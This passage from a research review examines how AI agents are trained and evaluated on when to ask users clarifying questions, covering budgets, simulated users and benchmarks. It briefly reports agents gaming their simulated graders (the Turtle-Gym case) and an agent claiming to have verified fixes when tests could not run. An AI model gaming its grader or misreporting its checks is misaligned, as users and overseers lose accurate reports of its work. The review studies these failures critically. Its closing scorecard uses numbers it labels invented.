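| Budget 0.75 | 0.782 and 0.719 | 0.761 and 0.748 |
| Budget 1.0 | 0.859 and 1.072 | 0.778 and 0.764 |

With a budget of 0.75, accuracy rose by 5.8 to 7.1 points and the agent asked fewer questions than before training. With a budget of 0.5, it asked about half as many questions as the untrained model, with no significant change in accuracy.

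The budget held down the number of questions while the agent improved, but it did not cause the gain in accuracy. With budgets of 1.5 and 2.0, accuracy rose above the baseline even though the price stayed near zero throughout training. Part of the improvement was in writing code. At a budget of 1.0, accuracy on problems where the agent asked nothing was 81.1%, compared with 73.7% for the untrained model, although the two models may have skipped questions on different problems.

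The results also allow a rough estimate of how much each additional question helps. Raising the budget from 0.5 to 0.75 added about 0.3 questions and 5 points of accuracy, or 0.18 more solved problems per additional question. Raising it from 0.75 to 1.0 added about 0.2 questions and less than 2 points, or 0.08 per additional question. A designer who considers the user's effort in answering one question equal to 0.1 of a solved problem would therefore choose a budget of 0.75. These estimates are imprecise because two runs with the same budget differed by as much as 3.6 points.

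With budgets of 0 and 0.25, accuracy fell below the baseline, and Rajput and Vogelstein conclude that suppressing questions too strongly is counterproductive. But neither agent kept to its budget. The agent with a budget of 0 was still asking questions at the end of the 80 rounds of training, and the one with a budget of 0.25 asked 0.417 questions per problem in the final test, almost as many as the agents with a budget of 0.5. So the two runs don't show how accurate an agent would be if it stayed within either budget.

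### Counting questions instead of messages

If the budget limited messages, the agent could put all its questions into one message. Rajput and Vogelstein instead have the simulated user count the separate pieces of information each message requests, so "What is X and what is Y?" counts as two questions. In one problem, the description left the sort order unclear and broke off in the middle of a rule about duplicates. An agent with a budget of 1.0 asked about both in a single message, which counted as two, and wrote correct code. The untrained model asked only about the order and missed the rule.

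This counting rule prevents the agent from having several bundled questions counted as one, but the agent can still ask broad questions. A request to describe everything a function should do counts as one question. In another problem, the description ended at "You need to return the sum of squared", and the trained agent asked, "What is the task?" That was sensible because the user could describe the task in one sentence, but the question would still count as one if the answer were a full specification.

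Because the budget is an average, the agent can skip questions on easy problems and ask several on hard ones. With budgets of 0.5 and 0.75, agents asked more when a description had two or three defects than when it had one. A strict cap on each task would prevent some of these extra questions. However, an average protects individual users less, because one user may get four questions as long as others get none. Nothing enforces the budget after training, so the agent will probably exceed it if people send vaguer requests than those in the training data.

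The evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and 303 training problems, which are variants of only 64 originals. Every description was degraded, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent asks no questions when a request is complete. The right budget also depends on the share of real requests that are incomplete.

Rajput and Vogelstein argue that penalty methods need a separate search for the right coefficient at each budget. Their method avoids the search, but they still trained a new model for each budget, which took about 11 hours on two graphics processors.

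### Stating the price in the prompt

A single model can cover many prices if the prompt states the current one. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model that can answer an ambiguous question directly, list an answer for each possible meaning, or ask the user what they meant. Its reward is

accuracy − α × number of clarifying questions − β × number of words in the final answer.

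Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and the prompt gives the values of α and β. One question in the data is how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. Suppose the model knows both answers, considers the two meanings equally likely, and needs one word for a single answer and ten words to list both. The rewards would then be:

| Prices | Guess | Ask | List both |
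|---|---|---|---|
| Questions cheap (α = 2), words expensive (β = 5) | 45 | 93 | 50 |
| Questions expensive (α = 20), words cheap (β = 0.1) | 49.9 | 79.9 | 99 |

A voice assistant might use the first setting, since long lists are tedious to hear, and a desktop application might use the second.

Berant and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B by Reinforced Self-Training, which alternates between generating conversations and imitating the best ones. The model first held many conversations about each question with a simulated user, at randomly chosen prices. The researchers then grouped the conversations by price and by the model's sequence of actions, such as asking and then answering. For each price, they found the sequence with the highest average reward across all the meanings of the question, and trained the model on the best conversations that followed it. They repeated the process three times.

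Averaging matters because a guess can be right by luck. In the Louisville example, a correct guess scores higher than asking, but guessing is right only half the time. Without the grouping, the model would learn from the lucky guesses. The method may also keep the model from learning to stop asking questions, because α is zero in about a third of the conversations. Asking is then the best choice whenever it helps, so the training data always contain useful questions.

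The table shows how often models asked questions on AmbigQA, a set of trivia questions, many of them ambiguous. Berant and colleagues only prompted the two Gemini models, both from 2025, with the prices and the reward formula.

| Model | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |

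Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the price per question rose. Gemini 3 Flash asked fewer, but it responded less strongly to price than the trained model did. Newer models may follow a stated price better, so a designer should test how well an existing model does this before training one.

On PACIFIC, the questions about financial reports, the trained model asked a question for 42.9% of ambiguous queries and 20.6% of clear ones. A policy that picked the best action in hindsight would have done so for 43.5% and 15.6%. These overall rates don't show that the model was less reliable on individual queries. When raising α from 0 to 20 should have changed its decision to ask, it made the right change 62% of the time on PACIFIC and 45% on AmbigQA.

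At prices the model had not seen in training, its ask rate interpolated smoothly between its rates at the neighboring trained prices, on both sets of questions. Berant and colleagues report only how often it asked at the new prices, not whether it chose the right queries. They also allowed at most one clarifying question per conversation, so the results don't show whether a stated price can control a long exchange. Someone still has to choose the price for each user. The researchers suggest inferring it from the user's preferences or feedback but leave this to future work.

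### Stating the budget instead

A designer could give the agent a question budget in the prompt instead of a price. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) did this for computing resources in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. Their agents received a limit on words generated, calls to other programs or steps taken, and saw how much was left after each turn. None of the budgets covered questions to a user, but the same training could apply to question budgets.

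Simply stating the limit had little effect. An untrained 9-billion-parameter model completed only 37% of its tasks within a limit of 36 steps. Training with a penalty for exceeding the limit improved the completion rate substantially, and the improvement extended to limits the agents had not seen.

Methods that adjust a single price have a problem when they train on many budgets at once. Suppose half the users allow one question and half allow five, and the agent always asks three. The average number of questions matches the average budget, so the price doesn't change, even though half the users get three times as many questions as they allowed. Lamb and colleagues avoid this by learning a separate price for each budget used in training.

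The penalty for going over the limit also matters. One reward gave zero to any attempt that exceeded the limit, and another gave −1. The −1 reward kept agents within the limit more reliably, but they completed fewer tasks. Their success rate was on average 6.0 points below the best method for each limit, compared with 3.3 points for the zero reward. With −1, an agent scores higher by failing within the limit than by succeeding just outside it. Applied to questions, this would favor a wrong fix over one additional question, which makes sense only if the user has strictly forbidden that question.

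### Several agents and one user

So far, each agent has had the user to itself. In practice, one person may supervise several agents, and answering one of them makes the others wait. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this situation. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period it can search for it, work on parts of the task that don't need it, or send the user a question. The user is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The total cost to minimize is the sum of four parts:

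- a cost for each question sent, because it interrupts the user
- a cost for each question answered, because it takes the user's time
- a cost for each period in which a task remains unfinished, which is higher for urgent tasks
- a cost for each search

The first two costs differ because an agent can keep searching after it asks. If it finds the information before the user answers, it withdraws the question, so the user has been interrupted but doesn't have to answer.

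Wang and colleagues' main result is that no ranking based on each task alone can always identify the question to answer first. They prove this with an example. Task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the information by searching. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. If these are the only tasks, the user should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 compared with 6.14 for answering B first. Adding task C, which is the least urgent and which only the user can resolve, reverses this order even though A and B have not changed. The expected total cost is then 7.36 for answering B first and 7.65 for answering A first. While the user answers B, A's agent will probably find its own information, which leaves the user free for C.

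Computing the best policy takes too long when there are many tasks, so the researchers estimate how much each pair of tasks would delay each other and add up these delays. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, their policy cost on average 0.07% more than the best one, and 18% to 31% less than three simple rules, such as always asking or searching once before asking. They also tested the policy with language-model agents on purchasing tasks. When the user was rarely available and searching was expensive, it cost 11% less than a version that ignored the other agents, close to the 9% their model predicted. The agents asked three questions for every four tasks instead of four, and found the remaining answers themselves.

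The model also shows why fewer questions aren't always better. Suppose an agent has an even chance of finding the information in one search, and the user is available half the time. With suitable costs, an agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if that fails, so the user answers in 50% of cases. An agent with other work should ask first, then continue that work if the user is available or search if not. The user answers in 75% of cases, but the total cost is lower than if that agent searched first. A fixed question budget would discourage this agent from asking at the best time.

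This is a planning method, not a training reward. It assumes that answers and search results are always correct, that agents never guess, and that the designer knows how likely each search is to succeed. A designer could combine the two approaches by training agents as Berant and colleagues did and raising the stated price when several questions are waiting. The result about rankings means that a single price can't always produce the best order, but it could still reduce the number of questions an overloaded user receives.

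### A budget measured in effort

Rajput and Vogelstein's budget charges the same for a date as for an afternoon of debugging. PPP distinguishes between them, but its designer has to choose the penalties by hand. The two methods fit together if the budget limits the user's time instead of the number of questions. A grader estimates how many minutes each answer takes, the designer sets a budget of *D* minutes per task, and training adjusts a price per minute:

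new λ = old λ + *s* × (average minutes in the batch − *D*),

where *s* controls the size of each step and λ again can't fall below zero. The reward is the task reward minus λ times the minutes.

Suppose the budget is 2 minutes per conversation, *s* is 0.01 and the price is 0.020 per minute. In a batch of 32 conversations, the agent asks 35 one-minute questions and three 15-minute questions. These take 80 minutes in total, or 2.5 per conversation, so the price rises to 0.025 per minute. A one-minute question now costs 0.025 and a 15-minute question costs 0.375.

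The price determines which questions are worth asking. In the date-filter example, one 15-minute question led to a working fix 90% of the time, three one-minute questions 75% of the time, and a guess 40% of the time. The long question has the highest expected reward when the price is below 0.0125 per minute. The three short questions are best between 0.0125 and about 0.117, and guessing is best above that. A generous budget would therefore allow the hard 15-minute question, which PPP's fixed penalty of 0.5 rules out here.

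The budget could also include the time users spend correcting mistakes. A tight budget would then discourage guessing as well as asking, because wrong guesses would also use it up.

This design would have some known problems. If the grader overestimates the time needed for every answer by half, the agent will ask less than the designer intended. If it underestimates the time only for broad questions, the agent will learn to ask those. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also cancel much of the effect of changing the price. The designer would have to omit that division, as Lamb and colleagues do, or standardize the reward and the minutes separately before applying the price.

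None of these studies trained an agent on a budget of this kind. Zhang and colleagues came closest, but they used their question cap and attention cost only to evaluate agents. They found that the best cap depends on the model. When they valued one unit of attention cost at three points of task reward out of 100, the three models that gained most from asking questions did best with two or three questions per task, and the other five did best with one. A budget chosen before training may therefore be too tight once the agent has learned to ask well.

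It is also unknown whether an adjustable price would do better than PPP's fixed penalties. To find out, researchers could train the same agent with each method, using the same simulated users and the same mix of vague and complete requests, and set the budget to the minutes of user time that the fixed-penalty agent uses. Any difference in task success would then come from how well each agent uses that time.

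## Testing what a trained agent asks, with simulated and real users

An agent's score on its own question reward is weak evidence that people will find its questions easy, however that reward is designed. In PPP, GPT-5-Nano both answers the agent's questions as the simulated user and grades them, so a mistake in one role can carry over to the other. Suppose the agent asks which release introduced a bug, and the full bug report doesn't say. If the simulated user invents a version number as if it knew the answer, it may well grade the question as low effort, even though a real user would have to try several old releases to find out.

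Training makes this worse because the agent spends 200 steps learning to earn good grades from one model, GPT-5-Nano. Its score may rise because it learns to ask easier questions, or because it learns wording that the model grades leniently. In the Turtle-Gym puzzle, agents learned to confuse a small simulated user and lost much of their reward when GPT-4o replaced it.

### Changing the simulated user

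Sun and colleagues tested their finished agent on the same bug reports with four other models simulating the user. The first row shows the simulator used in training.

| Simulated user | Task success | Low-effort share | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 56.7 | 85.6 | 83.7 |
| GPT-5 | 58.1 | 89.5 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.7 | 86.9 | 95.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.7 | 74.9 | 92.1 |

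These results suggest that the agent did not mainly learn to exploit GPT-5-Nano. If it had, its low-effort share should have dropped with the other simulators, but it rose with three of them and barely changed with GPT-4o.

Sun and colleagues conclude that performance varies only slightly. This fairly describes task success, but the low-effort share varies by 14.6 points, nearly half of the 31.85 points the agent gained in training. They give no scores for the untrained model with the other simulators, so the gain might be larger or smaller if GPT-5 did the grading.

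All five simulators are OpenAI models, and each grades a question's effort by whether the full report contains the answer, so they could agree perfectly and still misjudge which questions people find easy to answer. To measure differences in grading alone, a designer could save the conversations from one simulator and have the others grade the questions in them.

### How simulated users differ from people

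Two studies compared simulated users with real ones on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. With simulated users, the agent succeeded less often on hard tasks and more often on moderately difficult ones than it did with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

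In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. This may be partly because simulated customers volunteer more information. A real customer might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a simulator supplies the full name, email address, order number and date. Short messages made up 29% of what people wrote and 1% of what GPT-4o wrote. An agent trained with such simulators may need to ask a person several questions to get the information a simulator would give in one answer.

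Simulators also judged the conversations too generously, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings exceeding people's by 18% of the scale. Better instructions may not easily close these gaps between simulators and people. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to reflect how people had behaved, some habits became more realistic, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Customer service differs from coding, so the gaps may be larger or smaller for PPP.

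### PPP's study with programmers

Sun and colleagues tested their agent with 33 people who had programming experience, most of whom had used other coding agents. Each session paired a participant at random with one of the first 100 bugs in SWE-Bench Verified and one of three agents: PPP's, the untrained Seed-OSS-36B, or GPT-5. The interface hid the agent's name. Each agent worked on all 100 bugs, for a total of 300 sessions, or about nine per participant.

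Each session began with a short request. The participant then answered the agent's questions, asked for changes, and stopped when the work seemed finished. A questionnaire followed, with nine rating questions and two open-ended ones.

| | PPP | GPT-5 | Seed-OSS-36B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 3.75 | 3.79 | 3.45 |
| Problems resolved | 71% | 85% | 70% |

PPP's agent asked a question in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other two agents. Participants said it asked about the right number of questions in 79% of cases, and they often complained that the others asked too few. They also rated its questions more helpful.

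PPP's agent nearly matched GPT-5's rating although it resolved fourteen fewer bugs. Sun and colleagues attribute this to its interaction skills. That is plausible, but the study can't show that the question reward in particular was responsible, because the agent had also learned to follow user preferences and no participant worked with a version trained without the question reward.

The ratings are also imprecise. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two averages of 100 sessions has a standard error of about 0.14. PPP's lead of 0.30 over the untrained model is then about two standard errors, and the gap of 0.04 to GPT-5 is negligible. The uncertainty is probably larger than this because each person rated several sessions.

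More surprisingly, the trained model asked more questions but resolved only one more bug in 100 than the untrained model. In simulation, the untrained model had repaired just 29% of these bugs when they were described vaguely. Sun and colleagues may have counted repairs differently in the two experiments, but the participants could also help far more than a simulated user, because they could see the full bug report and the official fix and could correct the agent without waiting for a question. Such a user can soon correct an agent's wrong guess, so the study probably understates how much asking would help someone who doesn't know the solution.

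It probably understates the work of answering too, since the details were on the screen. Even so, PPP's agent asked more high-effort questions than the other agents, although such questions had stayed rare in training. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to a gap between simulated and real effort. Some increase was likely because the agent asked questions in almost three times as many sessions. They don't report what share of its questions were high-effort, which would show whether the training had failed or the agent had asked more questions of every kind.

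Participants complained that the agent asked too many questions, that some were too general or repeated, and that it kept repeating itself without making progress when they couldn't supply a detail. PPP's reward does little to prevent repeated questions, since it doesn't penalize asking the same easy question twice. Participants also noted that the agent sometimes claimed to have verified a fix when the tests couldn't run, which leaves users to check the fix themselves.

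The study shows that programmers with the answers in front of them accept a question on nearly every vague request, but it doesn't show that the agent saves them time. Sun and colleagues report no times. They paid 5 dollars a task, at about 30 dollars an hour, which implies sessions of around ten minutes, so nobody would have spent hours debugging to answer a question.

### Scoring the decision to ask

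*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combines success rate and question count in a test called RegretBench, since neither measure alone shows how many questions were wasted. The test contains ambiguous requests such as "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?", each with a hidden list of things the user might mean. The model can ask up to five questions in its own words. A program matches each question to a detail that would distinguish the possible meanings, such as the country, and a simulated user replies.

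A conversation scores 1 if the model settles on the right meaning and 0 otherwise. The test then subtracts penalties for the length of the model's messages and for faults such as irrelevant questions or questions asked after the meaning is clear.

Regret is the amount by which this score falls short of a reference planner's. The planner is a program that chooses questions under the same rules and charges, with access to the list of possible meanings. It is a strong policy within the test, though perhaps not the best one conceivable. To make easy and hard requests comparable, Ta and colleagues divide regret by the most that asking could have gained:

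normalized regret = (planner's score − model's score) / (planner's score − score for answering at once).

Suppose the planner averages 0.98 on the Fort Amsterdam request, guessing immediately averages 0.50, and the model averages 0.74. The model's normalized regret is 0.24/0.48 = 0.5, so it achieved half of the planner's improvement over guessing immediately. A regret of 0 means the model matches the planner, 1 means it does no better than guessing immediately, and anything higher means it does worse.

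These are four of the results on factual questions, with a cooperative simulated user:

| Model | Right meaning | Questions | Score | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 | 8.75 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.002 | 0.27 | 1.02 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning equally often, but Scout asked almost one more question per request and lost nearly all the benefit of asking. K2-V2 almost never asked, so its normalized regret was close to 1. K2-Think V2 asked too many questions, but most of its very large regret came from their length. Its length penalty per question was about twelve times GPT-4.1's.

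Less helpful users reduced the value of asking. When the user gave vague replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked an average of 1.98 questions instead of 1.07, and its normalized regret rose from 0.75 to 0.96, which is only slightly better than guessing.

RegretBench's length penalty doesn't count the user's side of the conversation, so a short question that needs a long answer incurs almost no penalty. A designer could penalize the user's estimated time instead of length and keep the rest of the method. The test also contains only requests that need clarifying, so it can't detect when an agent asks questions about complete requests.

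### Removing details from long tasks

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a test that does include unnecessary questions. They took tasks from three benchmarks, which cover code repair, office work in a simulated company and the use of online tools. They kept tasks that agents did reasonably well on with full instructions, then had a language model remove one or two details. One payroll task, for instance, lost the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings.

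The researchers then ran agents on the shortened tasks several times and sorted the tasks by outcome. They called a task critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded and the results varied, and benign if the attempts succeeded with the same result, because agents could fill in the missing detail themselves. They discarded shortened tasks that had turned into different but complete ones, as when "find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find all users". The final set has 121 critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign tasks.

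The sorting matters because a good agent should usually ask a question when the gap in a shortened request is critical, and seldom when it is benign.

The following results are for 100 code-repair tasks. Success means that at least one of three attempts worked.

| Model | Attempts with a question | Success without a user | Success with a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 69% | 73% |
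| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

GPT-5.2 gained 22 points when it had someone to ask, while the models that rarely asked gained little or nothing. On the tasks with critical gaps, GPT-5.2 rose from 0% to 71%, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed below 40%.

However, asking more questions didn't always help. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 points, but Sonnet gained 0.17 points per question and GPT-5.2 gained 0.07. An agent that rarely asks can also have a high ratio but a smaller total gain. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro asked in 18% of attempts and had the best ratio, 0.24, but it gained 4.8 points in total while GPT-5.2 gained 6.5. Designers should report the total gain next to the ratio.

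Pu and colleagues also had a language model judge flag questions that were repeated, that the request already answered, that the agent could have settled by exploring, or that packed several questions into one. The judge found that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of its attempts and too little in 21%, while Gemini 3 Flash asked too much in 8% and too little in 31%. These percentages include only attempts with at least one question, so an agent that never asks is not flagged for asking too little. *CONTRA* (2026) describes the same two errors in other coding systems. Agents that decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary questions, while ClarifyGPT, which asks when its draft programs behave differently from one another, asks many unnecessary ones.

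The ask rates in LHAW are probably higher than in normal use because the instructions warned agents that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. The user was again a language model, and Pu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the demands on the user's time.

### How often deployed agents ask

In real coding sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns. A turn is one user message and the work that follows it, whereas PPP measures ask rates per task. Sessions in their collection average about 13 user messages, so at this rate a session would contain about 0.4 questions on average, and at most about 40% of sessions would contain any. The untrained agents in PPP's study asked questions in 35% of tasks. In the coding sessions, agents asked in 6.8% of turns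 when the user wanted code written or changed and in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude Code asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted more often than agents asked. Users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and the researchers were surprised by how low the ask rate was. Their data misses sessions whose output the user abandoned, and the two studies may have counted questions differently.

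Anthropic lists the most common reasons why Claude Code stopped, as sorted by Claude itself. In 35% of cases it offered a choice between approaches, in 21% it wanted diagnostic information or test results, and in 13% it wanted to clarify a vague request. In another 12% it lacked credentials, and in 11% it wanted approval for an action. UserVille's vague prompts therefore cover only a small part of what a deployed agent asks about. The requests for test results could be necessary, like the question about the lights on the router, or they could be offloading. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

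Question counts can mislead even within one project. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examines logs of agents speeding up programs for graphics processors. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked the user 35 structured questions, and 24 of them included an option to accept the current result or stop. An ask rate would count these the same as questions about missing details.

### An audit procedure

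A designer can combine these methods to audit a trained agent, ideally alongside a version trained on the task reward alone:

1. Collect complete requests from real use and write a shortened version of each. Run the agent several times on both, with the instructions it will have in deployment, and record the ask rates. Use LHAW's method to identify which missing details are critical.
2. Whenever the agent fails on a shortened request without asking, restore the missing detail and run it again several times. If it now usually succeeds, count a missed question. If it still fails, a question would not have helped. PPP's evaluation rule treats both cases alike.
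3. Count the questions by effort grade, using a grader that played no part in training, and have people check a sample. Count each part of a bundled question separately, and mark questions that the request or the agent's own files could answer.
4. Count the corrections the user makes afterward, on complete requests as well as shortened ones.
5. Measure the user's total time for reading, answering, checking and correcting, until the result is acceptable.

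The last step needs people who know what a real user would know but can't see the solution. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents with simulated users on every task and with people on a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks, then checking whether the agents rank in the same order in both tests. With 100 independent sessions per agent, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect an agent that doesn't ask questions but not a small improvement.

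This sample scorecard shows invented results for three agents on 100 shortened requests, most of which lack a detail the agent needs, and on the complete versions of the same requests.

| Measure (invented numbers) | Sound agent | Silent agent | Offloading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask rate, shortened requests | 85% | 12% | 96% |
| Ask rate, complete requests | 10% | 2% | 60% |
| Missed questions, shortened requests | 8 | 55 | 3 |
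| Questions graded low / medium / high, shortened requests | 100 / 6 / 8 | 12 / 0 / 0 | 156 / 3 / 1 |
| Questions the agent could have answered itself | 5 | 0 | 90 |
| Conversations graded low effort, by PPP's rule | 77% | 40% | 93% |
| Corrections, shortened requests | 24 | 80 | 28 |
| Corrections, complete requests | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| Minutes answering, per shortened request | 1.8 | 0.1 | 6.4 |
| Minutes checking and correcting, per shortened request | 5.6 | 14.0 | 6.2 |
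| Total minutes, per shortened request | 7.4 | 14.1 | 12.6 |

The silent agent asks no hard questions, but it does poorly in the rows for missed questions and corrections. Most of the corrections it needs are on shortened requests. An agent that hands over unchecked drafts might ask just as rarely, but it would also need many corrections on complete requests.

The offloading agent scores best under PPP's rule because the full reports contain the answers to its broad questions. Its offloading is visible in its high ask rate on complete requests, the 90 questions it could have answered itself, and the 6.4 minutes its users spend answering.

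The totals assume 2 minutes to check each result and 15 minutes for each correction. If a correction took less than about 3 minutes, the silent agent would take up the least user time, despite its 55 missed questions. So a designer has to measure how long corrections take, as well as how many there are, before deciding that an agent asks too little.
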